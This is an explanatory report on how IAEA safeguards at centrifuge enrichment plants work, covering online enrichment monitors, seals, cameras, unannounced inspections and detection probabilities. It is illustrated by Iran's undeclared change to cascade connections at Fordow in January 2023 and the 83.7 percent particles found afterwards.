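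The online enrichment monitor (OLEM) is meant to be installed outside the cascade hall, where technicians can reach it more easily. In a large plant it usually sits on a unit header, where each reading is an average over several cascades. If one of ten equal cascades on a header switched from 3.67 to 20 percent while its flow stayed the same, the mixture would read 5.3 percent. Inspectors would notice, but they could not tell from the reading which cascade had changed, or that some of the gas was at 20 percent. A smaller change in a single cascade could fall within the measurement error.

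While Iran observed the JCPOA's ban on nuclear material at Fordow, the centrifuges there held no UF6 for an online enrichment monitor to measure. Inspectors had to check that uranium and the crossover pipes were absent, and a gamma-ray detector on an empty header would have helped little with that.

### If the enrichment level of the product rises

An OLEM is best suited to detecting changes that send gas of higher enrichment through the monitored pipe, whatever the cause. It can therefore detect batch recycling, which an inspector who looks only at the pipework could miss. A second monitor, on the feed header, would show the feed's enrichment jump from 0.71 percent to several percent before the richer product came out.

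The OLEM measures only gas that passes through the monitored pipe. *Acoustic Techniques* describes it as covering all of the declared gas in the unit headers, which leaves out any undeclared gas. If operators withdrew gas somewhere else, the instrument could still correctly measure the remaining gas at 3.67 percent. Inspectors therefore have to establish by other means that the plant has no other outlet for the gas.

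### If the flow stops

Operators have to stop a cascade to work on its pipes, so an interruption could be an early sign of reconfiguration. From July 1992, a development model of the older CEMO instrument monitored eight cascades separately at Urenco's plant in Capenhurst, England. *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Friend and Ide, 1994) reports that it confirmed the production of low-enriched uranium and detected periods when UF6 operation stopped.

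What an OLEM would record during an interruption depends on whether the operators empty the pipe or leave gas in it. If they empty it, the pressure and the count both fall. The calculated enrichment soon becomes meaningless, because the formula divides a very small net count by a very small density, but the pressure record shows the interruption clearly. If they close valves and leave the pipe full, the count and the density stay the same, and so does the enrichment reading, because the formula has no term for flow. An inspector might notice that the usual small pressure changes had stopped, but a flow meter or the weight of the cylinders would show the interruption more directly.

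The loss of one cascade would be even less obvious on a unit header, because the others would keep the pipe supplied. Interruptions also have many ordinary causes, including maintenance and failed machines. The monitor can give inspectors the time of a stoppage to ask about, but they would have to go into the hall to find out what the operators did during it.

### If only the connection changes

If the operators changed a connection between cascades but the feed and product stayed at their declared enrichment levels, the formula implies that monitors on the feed and product headers would show no change. This is an inference, not a test result. The OLEM calculates enrichment from the count, the background and the density in one section of pipe, and the calculation does not include the route the gas took to get there. Similarly, an AI cluster's power meter measures electricity and does not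 directly record how the scheduler has grouped the chips.

Iran made this kind of change in 2010, when it connected two cascades at its pilot plant. The plant had no online enrichment monitor then. If the second cascade only recovered more uranium-235 from the depleted gas, as Iran said, the connection might not have changed the reading of a monitor on the product pipe.

A third monitor, on the tails, might have revealed it. Lebrun and colleagues note that the OLEM can measure feed, product and tails, and the three levels together determine what share of the feed becomes product. Take a plant with feed at 0.71 percent, product at 3.67 percent and tails at 0.29 percent. Since uranium-235 is neither created nor destroyed, the share is:

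(0.71 − 0.29) ÷ (3.67 − 0.29) = 12.4 percent

If a new connection reduced the tails to 0.20 percent, the share would rise to 14.7 percent, even though feed and product were unchanged.

Depleted gas gives a weak signal. At the same pressure and with the same constant as before, tails at 0.29 percent would produce about 1.2 counts a second, and tails at 0.20 percent about 0.8, on top of a background of 20. Averaging over a day would remove most of the random variation. But a 2 percent change in the background would be as large as the difference between the two tails signals, so inspectors would need to know accurately how much the deposits in that pipe contribute to the background.

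Measurements of flow would make the comparison more useful. *Continuous measuring the enrichment of the tails in GCEPs* (Liu, Lv and Ying, 2016) proposes combining the flow and enrichment level of the product with the enrichment level of the tails to calculate the separative capacity, in SWU, of a plant fed with natural uranium. A connection that made the cascades less efficient should lower that figure. At the Georges Besse II plant in France, inspectors already use weight data from the cylinder stations to check that the flows of uranium balance. Even with these data, inspectors there still make unannounced inspections and look at the cascade hall themselves, according to *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues, 2021).

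None of these instruments would detect an altered connection that also left the tails and the flows as declared. Such a change might produce nothing illicit at the time, but it could shorten a later move to higher enrichment because the operators would already have done the slow work on the pipes.

### UGES, the planned successor

A newer sensor, the UF6 Gas Enrichment Sensor (UGES), addresses the problem of deposits by replacing the single sodium iodide detector with an array of cadmium zinc telluride detectors behind two types of collimator. The mixture of gamma rays from the gas and from the pipe wall differs between the two types. The software can therefore use the two count rates to solve for the gas and the deposits separately, without waiting for the pressure to change. Ely, Chadwick and colleagues (2023) had already demonstrated this method in the laboratory in *A Next Generation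 On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) Prototype*.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Next-Generation Monitor Combats Nuclear Threats* (2026) describes a prototype that weighs less than 30 pounds and is about half the weight and size of the current OLEM. In January 2026 the laboratory expected tests at an IAEA center in the United Kingdom to run over the following months, long enough for deposits to build up in the pipes. Field testing would follow, according to Nuclear News' *IAEA, PNNL test new uranium enrichment monitor* (2026).

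If the tests succeed, inspectors should get fewer false alarms from deposits and learn sooner when the enrichment level really changes. Better separation of the gas signal from the background would also help with tails, where the background matters most. The sensor would still need the gas density to calculate an enrichment level, and neither account describes a new way to obtain it. The sensor also wouldn't show how the cascades upstream are connected.

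## What do seals, cameras and unannounced inspections add?

An online enrichment monitor (OLEM) cannot show how cascades are connected. A seal can show that nobody has opened a particular valve, port or storeroom, and a camera can show people working near the pipes. Inspectors have to go into the cascade hall to compare the pipes with the declared design. The chance of catching a changed connection therefore depends largely on how often they visit and whether the operator can predict the visits.

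### Seals

Inspectors put seals on things like valve covers and doors so that opening them leaves evidence. Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009) report in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* that the metal cap seal was still the IAEA's main type. Inspectors check these seals by replacing a random selection and looking for signs of tampering, so they learn of a broken seal only at their next visit.

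An electronic seal uses a fiber-optic loop and can report a change in its status without an inspector's visit. AFP reporters who toured the IAEA's equipment store after the 2015 deal saw fiber-optic seals and boxed cameras intended for Iran, according to Dawn.

An intact seal on a closed valve between two cascades shows that nobody has opened the valve, but it does not rule out a new pipe that bypasses it. An intact seal on a store of dismantled pipework shows that the operator has not reused the old pipes, but the operator could still have made new ones. Seals on an AI cluster's network equipment would likewise cover only the equipment they were attached to.

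Seals also break by accident, and inspectors then lose continuity of knowledge, the unbroken record that lets them rely on earlier measurements. They can measure a uranium cylinder again, but for a pipe connection they would have to trace the pipes again. The operator is also allowed to remove some seals after giving notice, for example to process the uranium in a sealed cylinder.

### Cameras

Durst and colleagues explain that operators and governments generally do not allow cameras in cascade halls because pictures could reveal how the centrifuges work. During the annual inventory, the IAEA often puts temporary cameras at the feed and withdrawal stations to watch cylinders arrive and leave. These cameras could show a cylinder going somewhere unexpected, but they would not show a new pipe inside the hall.

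Even a camera with a view of the pipes mainly records activity. Workers cutting a pipe might be repairing it or connecting two cascades, and an inspector may need to see the finished work to tell which.

### Comparing the pipes with the declaration

Inspectors examine the connections directly during design information verification (DIV), when they take the operator's design information questionnaire (DIQ) into the plant and check that the equipment matches it. The IAEA re-examines the design information at least once a year, and its inspectors may visit every month or quarter during construction.

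For design information verification (DIV) to work, inspectors must be able to follow each pipe from end to end. Durst and colleagues advise plant designers to label and color-code the headers, run them overhead in plain view or under removable floor hatches, and avoid hidden basements next to the cascade hall. In newer plants, inspectors have used a laser scanner to record the equipment in three dimensions. The scans are so detailed that the plant has to tightly control who can see them.

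A DIV shows the plant as it is on the day of the visit. It can reveal an undeclared pipe even if no gas has passed through it, which an OLEM cannot do. It is less useful if the operator can change the connections without changing the pipes. Hunt, in *Integrated Safeguards Concepts for Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plants*, warns that newer cascades can reconfigure automatically to stay efficient over a wide range of products. The pipes there could match the DIQ while the gas took a different route. Hunt therefore calls for continuous enrichment monitoring, and possibly for monitors or electronic seals on the valves.

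### Swipe samples

Inspectors also wipe surfaces in the plant with cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory. When UF6 leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms tiny particles of uranyl fluoride. These particles have the same enrichment level as the gas they came from, so particles on a wall or a pipe can reveal what the plant processed earlier.

The particles do not show which pipe the gas came from, and a brief overshoot in enrichment can leave the same evidence as deliberate production. Iran and the IAEA had to resolve this kind of ambiguity at Fordow in 2012, and again over particles inspectors collected there in January 2023.

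Swipes are also a poor way to detect the first step of a reconfiguration. Goldston and colleagues point out that gas escaping while operators alter the pipes is still at the plant's normal enrichment level, so its particles look ordinary. Particles of higher enrichment can appear only after the altered cascades start producing more highly enriched gas.

### How inspectors got into the cascade hall

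Today's rules for entering cascade halls come from a dispute in the 1970s. In PNNL's interview transcript *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors were refused entry to the cascade hall at the Almelo plant in the Netherlands. They could work outside the hall, but he says they could not give any assurance from there that the plant was not enriching to a higher level.

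The owners had a serious reason to object, since an inspector who saw the centrifuges up close might learn how to build them. Spreading that knowledge would undermine the purpose of the inspections. Walker (2017) writes in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* that disagreements, particularly about access, delayed a common approach for more than a decade.

Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* reports that six countries with centrifuge technology set up the Hexapartite Safeguards Project in November 1980 with the IAEA and Euratom, the European inspectorate. The six were the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia. The first three jointly owned the enrichment company Urenco, but Walker found that they struggled to agree even with each other. By late 1981, the British and Germans feared that the Dutch would make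 their own arrangement with the inspectors for the enrichment plant at Almelo.

*Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), a technical paper for the project, shows why keeping inspectors out was difficult. The team studied a planned American centrifuge plant at Portsmouth, Ohio. They considered 290 combinations of instrument, location, purpose and working method, judged 84 practicable and reduced these to ten candidate strategies. They stressed that nobody had yet established how effective the strategies were.

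Some of the ideas would have kept the inspector outside. In one, a plant employee would carry a camera around the hall and record whatever the inspector asked to see. Gordon and colleagues rejected it because the operator would control the camera and could misrepresent where it was. Radiation monitors could do more from a distance, including checking for highly enriched uranium from the roof or through openings in the wall. But Gordon and colleagues judged that none of the radiation monitors was relevant to confirming the plant's design, and that of the measures they selected, only looking at the equipment would confirm it.

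They also concluded that an inspector relying on sight alone would have to visit often, and would do better to bring instruments too. They provisionally estimated that an inspector with portable instruments would need to visit between once a week and once a month. Permanently installed monitors could reduce this to about once a quarter.

On 4 February 1983 the project settled on a compromise called limited-frequency unannounced access. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can enter the cascade hall without telling the operator the date in advance, but only a limited number of times a year, which reduces the risk of exposing secrets. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards*, the project also recommended a pass-or-fail gamma-ray test during these visits to confirm that the product gas is below 20 percent enrichment.

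In 2009 the IAEA was still using the 1983 approach in its basic form, according to *Defining the Needs for Non Destructive Assay* (Boyer, Swinhoe and colleagues, 2009). The paper also notes that the approach did not deal with an operator who secretly feeds extra uranium through the plant and takes out extra low-enriched product. The IAEA later added random inspections and a "mailbox", in which the operator files declarations that inspectors can check when they arrive.

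### What inspectors look for

Under the approach Durst and colleagues describe, inspectors make unannounced visits to the cascade hall 4 to 14 times a year, typically entering about two hours after they notify the authorities. They look for cascades reconnected in series and for feed or withdrawal equipment that should not be there. They may also measure the enrichment level in the header pipes and take swipe samples. The criteria also allow gas sampling in the hall, but operators seldom permit it.

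Inspectors compare the hall's thousands of pipes with albums of reference photographs taken when they last verified the layout. The albums contain sensitive information, so they normally stay at the plant in a locked enclosure sealed by both the IAEA and the national authority. Neither side can open the enclosure alone without leaving evidence.

Two hours is little time to undo pipework that took days to install. The larger weakness is that some countries do not allow unannounced inspections at night, on weekends or on holidays. If an operator knows that inspectors cannot come between Friday evening and Monday morning, they offer no protection during those two and a half days.

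### Inspections in Iran

The JCPOA gave inspectors daily access on request, far more than 4 to 14 visits a year. IAEA Director General Yukiya Amano told the agency's board that inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran and had put about 2,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation*. That averages about eight inspectors in the country each day.

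World Nuclear News' *IAEA knows more about Iran thanks to JCPOA* reports that inspector days had doubled since 2013 and that inspectors had taken hundreds of environmental samples. Cameras captured hundreds of thousands of images a day. An IAEA infographic on its work under the JCPOA shows that surveillance systems increased by more than 52 percent and daily images by more than 90 percent.

Inspectors had also made more than 60 "complementary access" visits by the time Amano spoke. These are short-notice visits under the Additional Protocol, a supplement to the safeguards agreement that lets inspectors go beyond the usual parts of declared plants. They are more useful for finding an undeclared workshop or a second plant than for checking a pipe inside a known cascade hall.

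In 2019 the IAEA carried out 432 inspections in Iran, more than in any earlier year, according to the European Leadership Network. Inspectors were present almost every day at several of the most important sites, whereas an even spread over the 21 facilities under safeguards would have meant one inspection every 18 days at each.

These totals cover Iran's whole nuclear program. They do not show how many seals were on cascade pipework, how many cameras had a view of it, or how often inspectors traced its connections. An inspector who came to Natanz to weigh cylinders might not have entered the cascade hall.

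### Detecting a change between visits

Goldston and colleagues propose a set of unattended instruments for large plants, where even frequent inspections may come too late. The instruments would alert the IAEA when it should send an inspector.

The first group would measure how much gas moves through the plant. Load cells are scales under the UF6 cylinders at the feed and withdrawal stations. With these and enrichment monitors on the headers, the IAEA could compare, in near real time, all the uranium entering a unit with all the uranium leaving it. In the reconfiguration that Goldston and colleagues studied, operators would have to shut off the normal flow in at least one unit, and the scales would record the interruption.

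In *Safeguard Analysis of Material Flows in a Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plant*, Cleary, Carchon and van der Meer ran computer simulations of a continuous weighing system and two ways of diverting material. The system detected both, but they had not tested it experimentally.

The scales belong to the operator, so the IAEA would not have fully independent data. Goldston and colleagues would like to add a flow meter under IAEA seal next to each enrichment monitor. They suggest several designs, from a simple pressure measurement across a narrowed section of pipe to a complex method that uses neutron pulses and needs no opening in the pipe. This may be hard. *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) calls an unobtrusive flow meter "an elusive technical goal".

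All these instruments share a weakness, which Goldston and colleagues acknowledge. The operator could tell the IAEA that a unit was off line for maintenance. The flow would then stop, as declared, and the instruments would record nothing suspicious. If units often went off line, as they do while a new plant is starting up, inspectors could not visit every time.

The second group of instruments would therefore monitor the pipes. Operators could use some of the cascades' sampling ports to connect cascades in a new way. The IAEA could identify these ports from the design information questionnaire (DIQ) and put electronic seals on them, and the operator would have to give notice before using a sealed port. If the operator opened an unusual number of them while a unit was supposedly undergoing maintenance, the IAEA would have a reason to visit.

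If operators installed new ports instead, Goldston and colleagues expect that some UF6 would escape. UF6 reacts with moist air to form uranium particles and hydrogen fluoride gas, and the gas is much easier to detect quickly. Commercial laser instruments can measure it along a path of more than 100 meters. Unlike a test for highly enriched uranium, this method would work at the very start of a reconfiguration, when the UF6 is still at its normal enrichment level.

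They also propose cameras with software that would compare the current view with the verified layout and report only that something had changed or that people were present, without sending pictures. This would automate what inspectors do with the photograph albums and might overcome the objection to cameras in the hall. A more speculative suggestion is a robot that patrols with a neutron detector, since a hidden cylinder holding kilograms of highly enriched UF6 would emit many neutrons.

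### False alarms

To protect commercial secrets, each instrument might send only two bits of information every six hours: whether it was working and whether a person needed to check something. The reference plant would have 24 enrichment monitors, three on each of its eight units, and together they would still send about 35,000 reports a year. If one report in a thousand were a false alarm, the IAEA would receive 35 false alarms a year from these monitors alone, more than twice the usual maximum number of unannounced visits.

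Goldston and colleagues require "extraordinarily low" false alarm rates and want alarms to trigger inspections only very rarely, because too many fruitless visits would damage the IAEA's credibility and disrupt the plant. They would also install only the instruments a particular plant needs. Walker and Goldston repeat both conditions in their later simulation study.

Waiting until several instruments agree can reduce false alarms, but the instruments around a cascade are not independent. Ordinary maintenance could open a sealed port, release a little hydrogen fluoride and bring people into the camera's view on the same afternoon. False reports could therefore coincide more often than once in a million, the rate for two independent instruments that each give one false report in a thousand. Goldston and colleagues say that the hydrogen fluoride sensors in particular would need study, so that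 routine work such as changing a cylinder did not set them off.

Instruments can also fail. In their 2010 paper, Boyer and colleagues estimate that the IAEA could meet its goals only if a monitoring system lost no more than a month of data a year at a smaller plant, or a week at a large one. If the enrichment monitor on the product header failed, they propose sending inspectors unannounced to check for highly enriched uranium.

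### How long can a change go unseen?

Suppose that inspectors come at random, on average once every T days, and that a visit is equally likely at any moment. The chance that they do not come at all during a period of t days is

e^(−t/T)

where e is about 2.718. With a visit every seven days on average, the chance that a change goes unseen for five days is

e^(−5/7) = 0.49, or 49 percent

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. If inspectors had a one-in-seven chance of visiting each day, decided by lot that morning, the chance of no visit for five days in a row would be (6/7)^5, or 46 percent. The formula gives a slightly higher figure because it allows visits at any moment, so two can sometimes fall on the same day.

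Because the formula does not include the time since the last visit, an operator who starts work an hour after the inspectors leave has the same 49 percent chance of five undisturbed days as one who starts ten days after. Starting right after a visit gives no advantage, because the inspectors are as likely to come back the next day as on any other day.

On a fixed weekly schedule, the same operator could start just after a visit and be certain of seven days without another. An operator who is inspected every week soon learns the schedule. If the operator did not know it, a fixed schedule would work better than a random one, because someone who started at an arbitrary time would get five clear days only by starting within two days after a visit, a chance of 2/7, or 29 percent.

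Random timing sometimes leaves long gaps between inspections. With an average of seven days between visits, there is a 14 percent chance that no inspector comes in the next two weeks.

The table shows the chance that a change goes unseen, given different average intervals between visits. The last two rows correspond to 14 and 4 visits a year, the two ends of the usual range.

| Average time between visits | Unseen for 5 days | Unseen for 20 days | Unseen for 30 days |
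|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 7 days | 49% | 6% | 1% |
| 26 days | 83% | 46% | 32% |
| 91 days | 95% | 80% | 72% |

The usual 4 to 14 visits a year are too few to catch a fast reconfiguration. Boyer and colleagues similarly conclude that unannounced inspections can detect the production of highly enriched uranium only if the operator needs about 20 to 30 days to make enough for one weapon, a pace they consider probable only in small plants. At 14 visits a year, inspectors would have a 54 percent chance of arriving within 20 days, just above the 50 percent that Boyer and colleagues use as the nominal detection target for checks on uranium cylinders.

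Under the JCPOA, visits to Iran's main enrichment plant could be more than frequent enough to work. Inspectors could come every day, and the plant would have needed more than a year to make enough material for one weapon from natural uranium.

Installing a pipe is much quicker than producing the material. But if the pipe stays in place, inspectors will eventually find it, on average T days after it appears. There is a 49 percent chance that they take at least five days to find it, which matters most if the operator can do something important in that time.

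The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognize the change whenever they visit. If they noticed it on only a random half of their visits, useful visits would come every 14 days instead of every seven, and the chance of missing the change for five days would rise from 49 to 70 percent. But misses may not be random. If the reference photographs do not cover that section of pipe, or the operator has changed the route with valves that look the same in either position, inspectors will probably miss the change on their next visit too, and visiting more often will not help.

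## What happened at Fordow in January 2023?

On 16 January 2023, Iran changed how two cascades at Fordow were connected without telling the IAEA. Inspectors found the change five days later, during an unannounced inspection. Swipe samples they took the next day contained uranium particles enriched to up to 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared that the two cascades would enrich uranium to no more than 60 percent.

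The inspectors were working under Iran's safeguards agreement, not the JCPOA. The JCPOA had barred enrichment at Fordow, but Iran resumed it there in November 2019, the year after the United States withdrew from the deal.

### The connection Iran declared in November 2022

By the autumn of 2022, Fordow had six cascades of IR-1 centrifuges and two cascades of 166 newer IR-6 centrifuges each. Iran had declared three ways of running the plant, according to the IAEA (2022). In the first, up to eight cascades could enrich natural uranium to 5 percent. In the second, up to eight could enrich 5 percent material to 20 percent. In the third, the IR-6 cascades could make 5 percent material, which connected pairs of IR-1 cascades would enrich to 20 percent.

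One of the two IR-6 cascades had modified sub-headers, which made it easier for Iran to change how the cascade operated. Iran had announced in a letter of 6 July 2022 that it would start feeding this cascade (IAEA, 2022). Below, "the modified cascade" refers to this one and "the unmodified cascade" to the other IR-6 cascade.

On 19 November 2022 the IAEA received a letter saying that Iran would enrich uranium to 60 percent at Fordow. Inspectors read the updated design information questionnaire (DIQ) at the plant the next day. It described a new arrangement in which the two IR-6 cascades would be connected to enrich uranium from up to 5 percent to up to 60 percent. On 22 November inspectors found the connected cascades already running, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022).

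The IAEA counts Fordow's 60 percent production from 21 November, two days after the letter arrived. It reminded Iran to give notice of design changes early enough for inspectors to adapt, and said it would inspect Fordow more often and more intensively. But it did not accuse Iran of breaching Article 45, which requires Iran to declare design changes in advance. Iran had at least declared the November connection before using it.

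### The change in January

Inspectors visited Fordow unannounced on 16 January 2023. Iran later told the IAEA that it had switched to a different connection that same day, after the inspection. When inspectors returned unannounced on 21 January, Iran was still feeding the two cascades with uranium enriched up to 5 percent and producing uranium enriched up to 60 percent, but the connection was "substantially different" from the one in the latest design information questionnaire (DIQ). Director General Rafael Grossi sent this account to the agency's board on 1 February in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023).

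On 23 January, the IAEA wrote to Iran that Iran's failure to declare the change in advance was inconsistent with Article 45, and asked for an updated DIQ. On 25 January, Iran provided one that reflected the new connection, and inspectors carried out a design information verification (DIV), which checks the plant against its declaration.

In its next quarterly report, the IAEA (2023) says instead that Iran provided the updated DIQ on 25 February. The report of 1 February cannot have described a document that arrived more than three weeks later, so either Iran supplied two updates or the IAEA got the date wrong. Two updates seem more likely, because the February DIQ also covered the centrifuges Iran planned to install in Fordow's other wing.

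On 28 February inspectors confirmed that Iran was still using the new connection, which it had declared by then, and had not gone back to the November one.

### What is public about the new connection?

The IAEA has never published a description of the new connection. AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog warns on covert Iran centrifuge changes* (2023) noted on the day of the first report that the agency had not specified what kind of change Iran had made. The IAEA also did not explain how the inspectors recognized the change, whether Iran had altered pipes or only valves, or why Iran did it.

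Footnotes in the later quarterly report show that the 60 percent product came from the unmodified cascade with the November connection and from the modified one with the January connection. The January connection may therefore have reversed the order in which the gas passed through the two cascades, though the IAEA does not confirm this.

Iran may have made the change simply to get more product from the same machines. Inspectors verified that Fordow produced 19.2 kilograms of UF6 enriched up to 60 percent between 21 November and 13 February, or about 0.23 kilograms a day. By 14 May the total was 42.8 kilograms, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) of 31 May, so the daily rate since February was about 0.26 kilograms, roughly 15 percent higher. This is weak evidence, because the earlier period included both the start-up in November and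 four weeks on the new connection.

### Did an inspector make a mistake?

Mohammad Eslami, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, said that the IAEA's report was "based on a mistake by an inspector" and that the issue had been "practically resolved" (Davenport, *IAEA Chief Sounds Alarm on Iran Nuclear Progress*, 2023). AFP's *US, allies criticize Iran's response to UN nuclear watchdog report* (2023) describes the claim slightly differently: an inspector had accidentally flagged the change as undeclared.

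Iran's Foreign Ministry argued that Iran had nothing new to declare. Its spokesman, Nasser Kanaani, said that Iran had notified the IAEA on 17 November, the date on its letter, and that "all the modes of enrichment have been specified in the data questionnaire" (World Nuclear News, *Four nations call on Iran to comply with its obligations*, 2023).

These two claims can both be true. A DIQ can list several ways of running a plant, as Fordow's already did. If the November version had included the January connection, an inspector who called it undeclared would have been wrong.

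However, Iran's actions make this hard to believe. According to the IAEA, Iran told the agency that it had changed the connection on 16 January, and then provided an updated DIQ to match. Iran would not have needed to update the DIQ if the old version had already covered the change, although it might have done so just to end the argument. Outsiders cannot check this against the November DIQ because the IAEA has published only a summary of it.

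The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied on 3 February that "Iranian claims that this action was carried out in error are inadequate" (German Federal Foreign Office, *Statement by France, Germany, the United Kingdom, and the United States*, 2023). They said they would judge Iran on the IAEA's reports and not on Iran's "purported intent".

Eslami blamed the inspector, but the four governments were rejecting a different claim, that Iran had made the change by accident. They may have heard a third explanation in private, or they may have paraphrased his loosely. Their reply is sound for an accidental change, since Article 45 makes no exception for mistakes. If the inspector had misread the DIQ, there would have been no breach. The governments were relying on the IAEA to have checked this.

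### Which duty did Iran breach?

Iran breached its duty under Article 45 to declare a relevant design change in advance. The IAEA applies this duty to a plant's "operational modes" as well as its equipment, so Iran had to declare a new way of running the cascades even if it had not installed any new pipes. In March the agency used slightly stronger language. *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2023) and Grossi's statement to the board (IAEA, 2023) both described the change as "contrary to" Iran's obligations, and Grossi's statement also called it significant.

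Iran could have made the same change lawfully under the safeguards agreement by declaring it early enough. But the JCPOA would have prohibited both the November and January connections, because it made Natanz Iran's only enrichment site for fifteen years.

The titles of the IAEA's reports can obscure this difference. The agency first reported the January change in its series of reports on the JCPOA and Security Council resolution 2231, which endorsed the deal. In March it also listed the change and the 83.7 percent particles in its separate report on the safeguards agreement, and said both fell under that agreement.

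Advance notice mattered even though the declared feed and product stayed the same. Once the modified cascade was producing the 60 percent gas, any sampling point or seal that inspectors had chosen for the unmodified cascade's product could have been in the wrong place. Grossi told the board that the undeclared change undermined the agency's ability to adapt its safeguards at Fordow.

### The particles at 83.7 percent

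On 22 January, the day after they found the new connection, inspectors carried out Fordow's monthly interim verification. They took swipes at the product sampling point, where enriched gas can be sampled before storage. The laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent. Albright, Burkhard and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, think the undeclared connection probably led the IAEA to take these swipes. They wrote for the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows Iran's nuclear program closely.

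The difference between 60 and 83.7 percent enrichment is larger than it looks, because the ratio of uranium-235 atoms to atoms of other isotopes rises from 1.5 to 5.1. Davenport notes that a state could use 84 percent material in a weapon, although weapons grade is usually higher.

Bloomberg reported the finding on 18 February, before the IAEA had told its board. A day later, in its first public response, the IAEA said only that it was discussing the results of recent verification work with Iran. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization, denied that Iran was enriching above 60 percent. Liechtenstein (2023) writes in *UN report says uranium particles enriched up to 83.7 percent found* that Kamalvandi portrayed such particles as a momentary side effect of making 60 percent product, but that experts thought so large a difference would look suspicious to inspectors.

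The IAEA had meanwhile told Iran that the particles were inconsistent with its declaration and asked where they came from. Iran replied in a letter dated 20 February that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it began making 60 percent product in November 2022, or while it was replacing a feed cylinder.

Inspectors had also found particles at Fordow in 2012 that were enriched above the 20 percent Iran then declared, and the IAEA judged Iran's explanation "not inconsistent" with its own assessment. But the passage the IAEA quotes from Iran's letter does not mention the switch on 16 January, which was also a transition and came only six days before the swipes. A swipe cannot show when a particle formed, so the 83.7 percent particles may have come from the new connection or may already have been there. A clean swipe from the same point in December would have narrowed the dates,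 but the IAEA's accounts of the case mention none.

### Was there more than a trace?

On 26 February inspectors sampled the cylinder that had been collecting Fordow's 60 percent product since November. The uranium in it was still enriched to no more than 60 percent. If Iran had been adding 83.7 percent uranium to that cylinder for long, the average would have been higher.

A short burst would have made little difference. Suppose that 100 grams of the roughly 19.2 kilograms of UF6 in the cylinder had been at 83.7 percent and the rest at exactly 60 percent. The average would have risen by

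(83.7 − 60) × 0.1 ÷ 19.2 = 0.12 percentage points

Inspectors could detect even that small increase only if they knew the enrichment level of the rest of the material very precisely. The result therefore makes large-scale production unlikely and is consistent with a brief fluctuation, but it cannot show whether anyone withdrew a small amount of gas somewhere else.

Between 22 February and 19 March, Iran gave the IAEA more information and operating data, which the agency compared with its own results. In a letter of 30 March, the agency concluded that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and said it had no further questions at that stage. It had found no sign that Iran had accumulated uranium enriched above 60 percent.

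The IAEA still could not confirm that all the material was accounted for. It first needed the results of the annual physical inventory, which inspectors completed around the beginning of May and were still evaluating at the end of the month. The European Union made the same point in a statement to the board, published by its diplomatic service, the EEAS.

### The institute's doubts

In March, before the IAEA reached its assessment, Albright and colleagues worried that Iran might have tested a way to make near-weapons-grade uranium without the IAEA noticing, or might have drawn off a small amount of it. They also asked why Iran had not reported the high enrichment itself, as it had reported earlier fluctuations at the pilot plant. If Iran had not known about the high enrichment, they argued, it was running the cascades dangerously, with too little attention to the risk of an accidental chain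 reaction.

The failure to report is the strongest of these points because Iran itself had set the precedent, but it is consistent with carelessness as well as concealment. A secret test would also have been risky because inspectors could enter the plant with as little as two hours' notice.

The IAEA's later assessment did not fully satisfy the institute. In *The IAEA's Iran NPT Safeguards Report*, Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2023) accept that the high enrichment appears to have happened only once, but say that this finding leaves open whether Iran did it on purpose. Grossi had earlier said that his inspectors would be able to tell a "one time shot" from "a more dedicated effort". That distinction would not settle intent, because a single deliberate test would also have happened only once.

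The Institute for Science and International Security also objected to the wording. Its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, published on 6 June 2023, explains that the IAEA has used "not inconsistent" in the past when it had too little evidence to say "consistent". The agency could therefore return to the matter. The IAEA published no details of its analysis and did not report whether it had checked for false data from Iran.

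The IAEA said it had evaluated the data independently, against its own verification results. Without those results, outside readers can't judge how rigorously the agency tested Iran's explanation. The public evidence supports an unplanned fluctuation at least as well as a covert experiment, but it doesn't rule out either.

### Which measure caught the change?

Inspectors found the new connection during an unannounced inspection, as Britain, France and Germany stressed in a statement to the board in June (UK Government, *Safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2023). Inspectors also needed the design information questionnaire (DIQ) that Iran had submitted the previous November, because without it they would have had nothing to compare the connection with.

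Fordow had no enrichment monitor in January 2023. The IAEA had removed its online enrichment monitor (OLEM) from the main Natanz plant in June 2022 at Iran's request, along with its other JCPOA equipment. The agency installed Fordow's first enrichment monitor in spring 2023, under the safeguards agreement, and was still calibrating it at the end of May. Grossi said it would alert the agency to another "oscillation" in real time.

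Such a monitor on the product pipe would probably not have detected the new connection, because the declared feed and product were the same before and after the switch. It might have recorded an interruption on 16 January if Iran had to stop the flow to make the change.

The monitor would have been more useful for dating the particles. If the new monitor averaged its readings over ten minutes, as the OLEM did in tests, two minutes of gas at 83.7 percent among eight minutes at 60 percent would give

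(2 × 83.7 + 8 × 60) ÷ 10 = 64.7 percent

if the density stayed constant. A jump of almost five percentage points should be noticeable. A high reading in November would have supported Iran's explanation, while a high reading just after 16 January would have pointed to the new connection.

The swipes could not have revealed the connection either, and they were slow. Inspectors took them on 22 January, and the result became public almost four weeks later. The IAEA's account of how it found the change does not mention seals or cameras.

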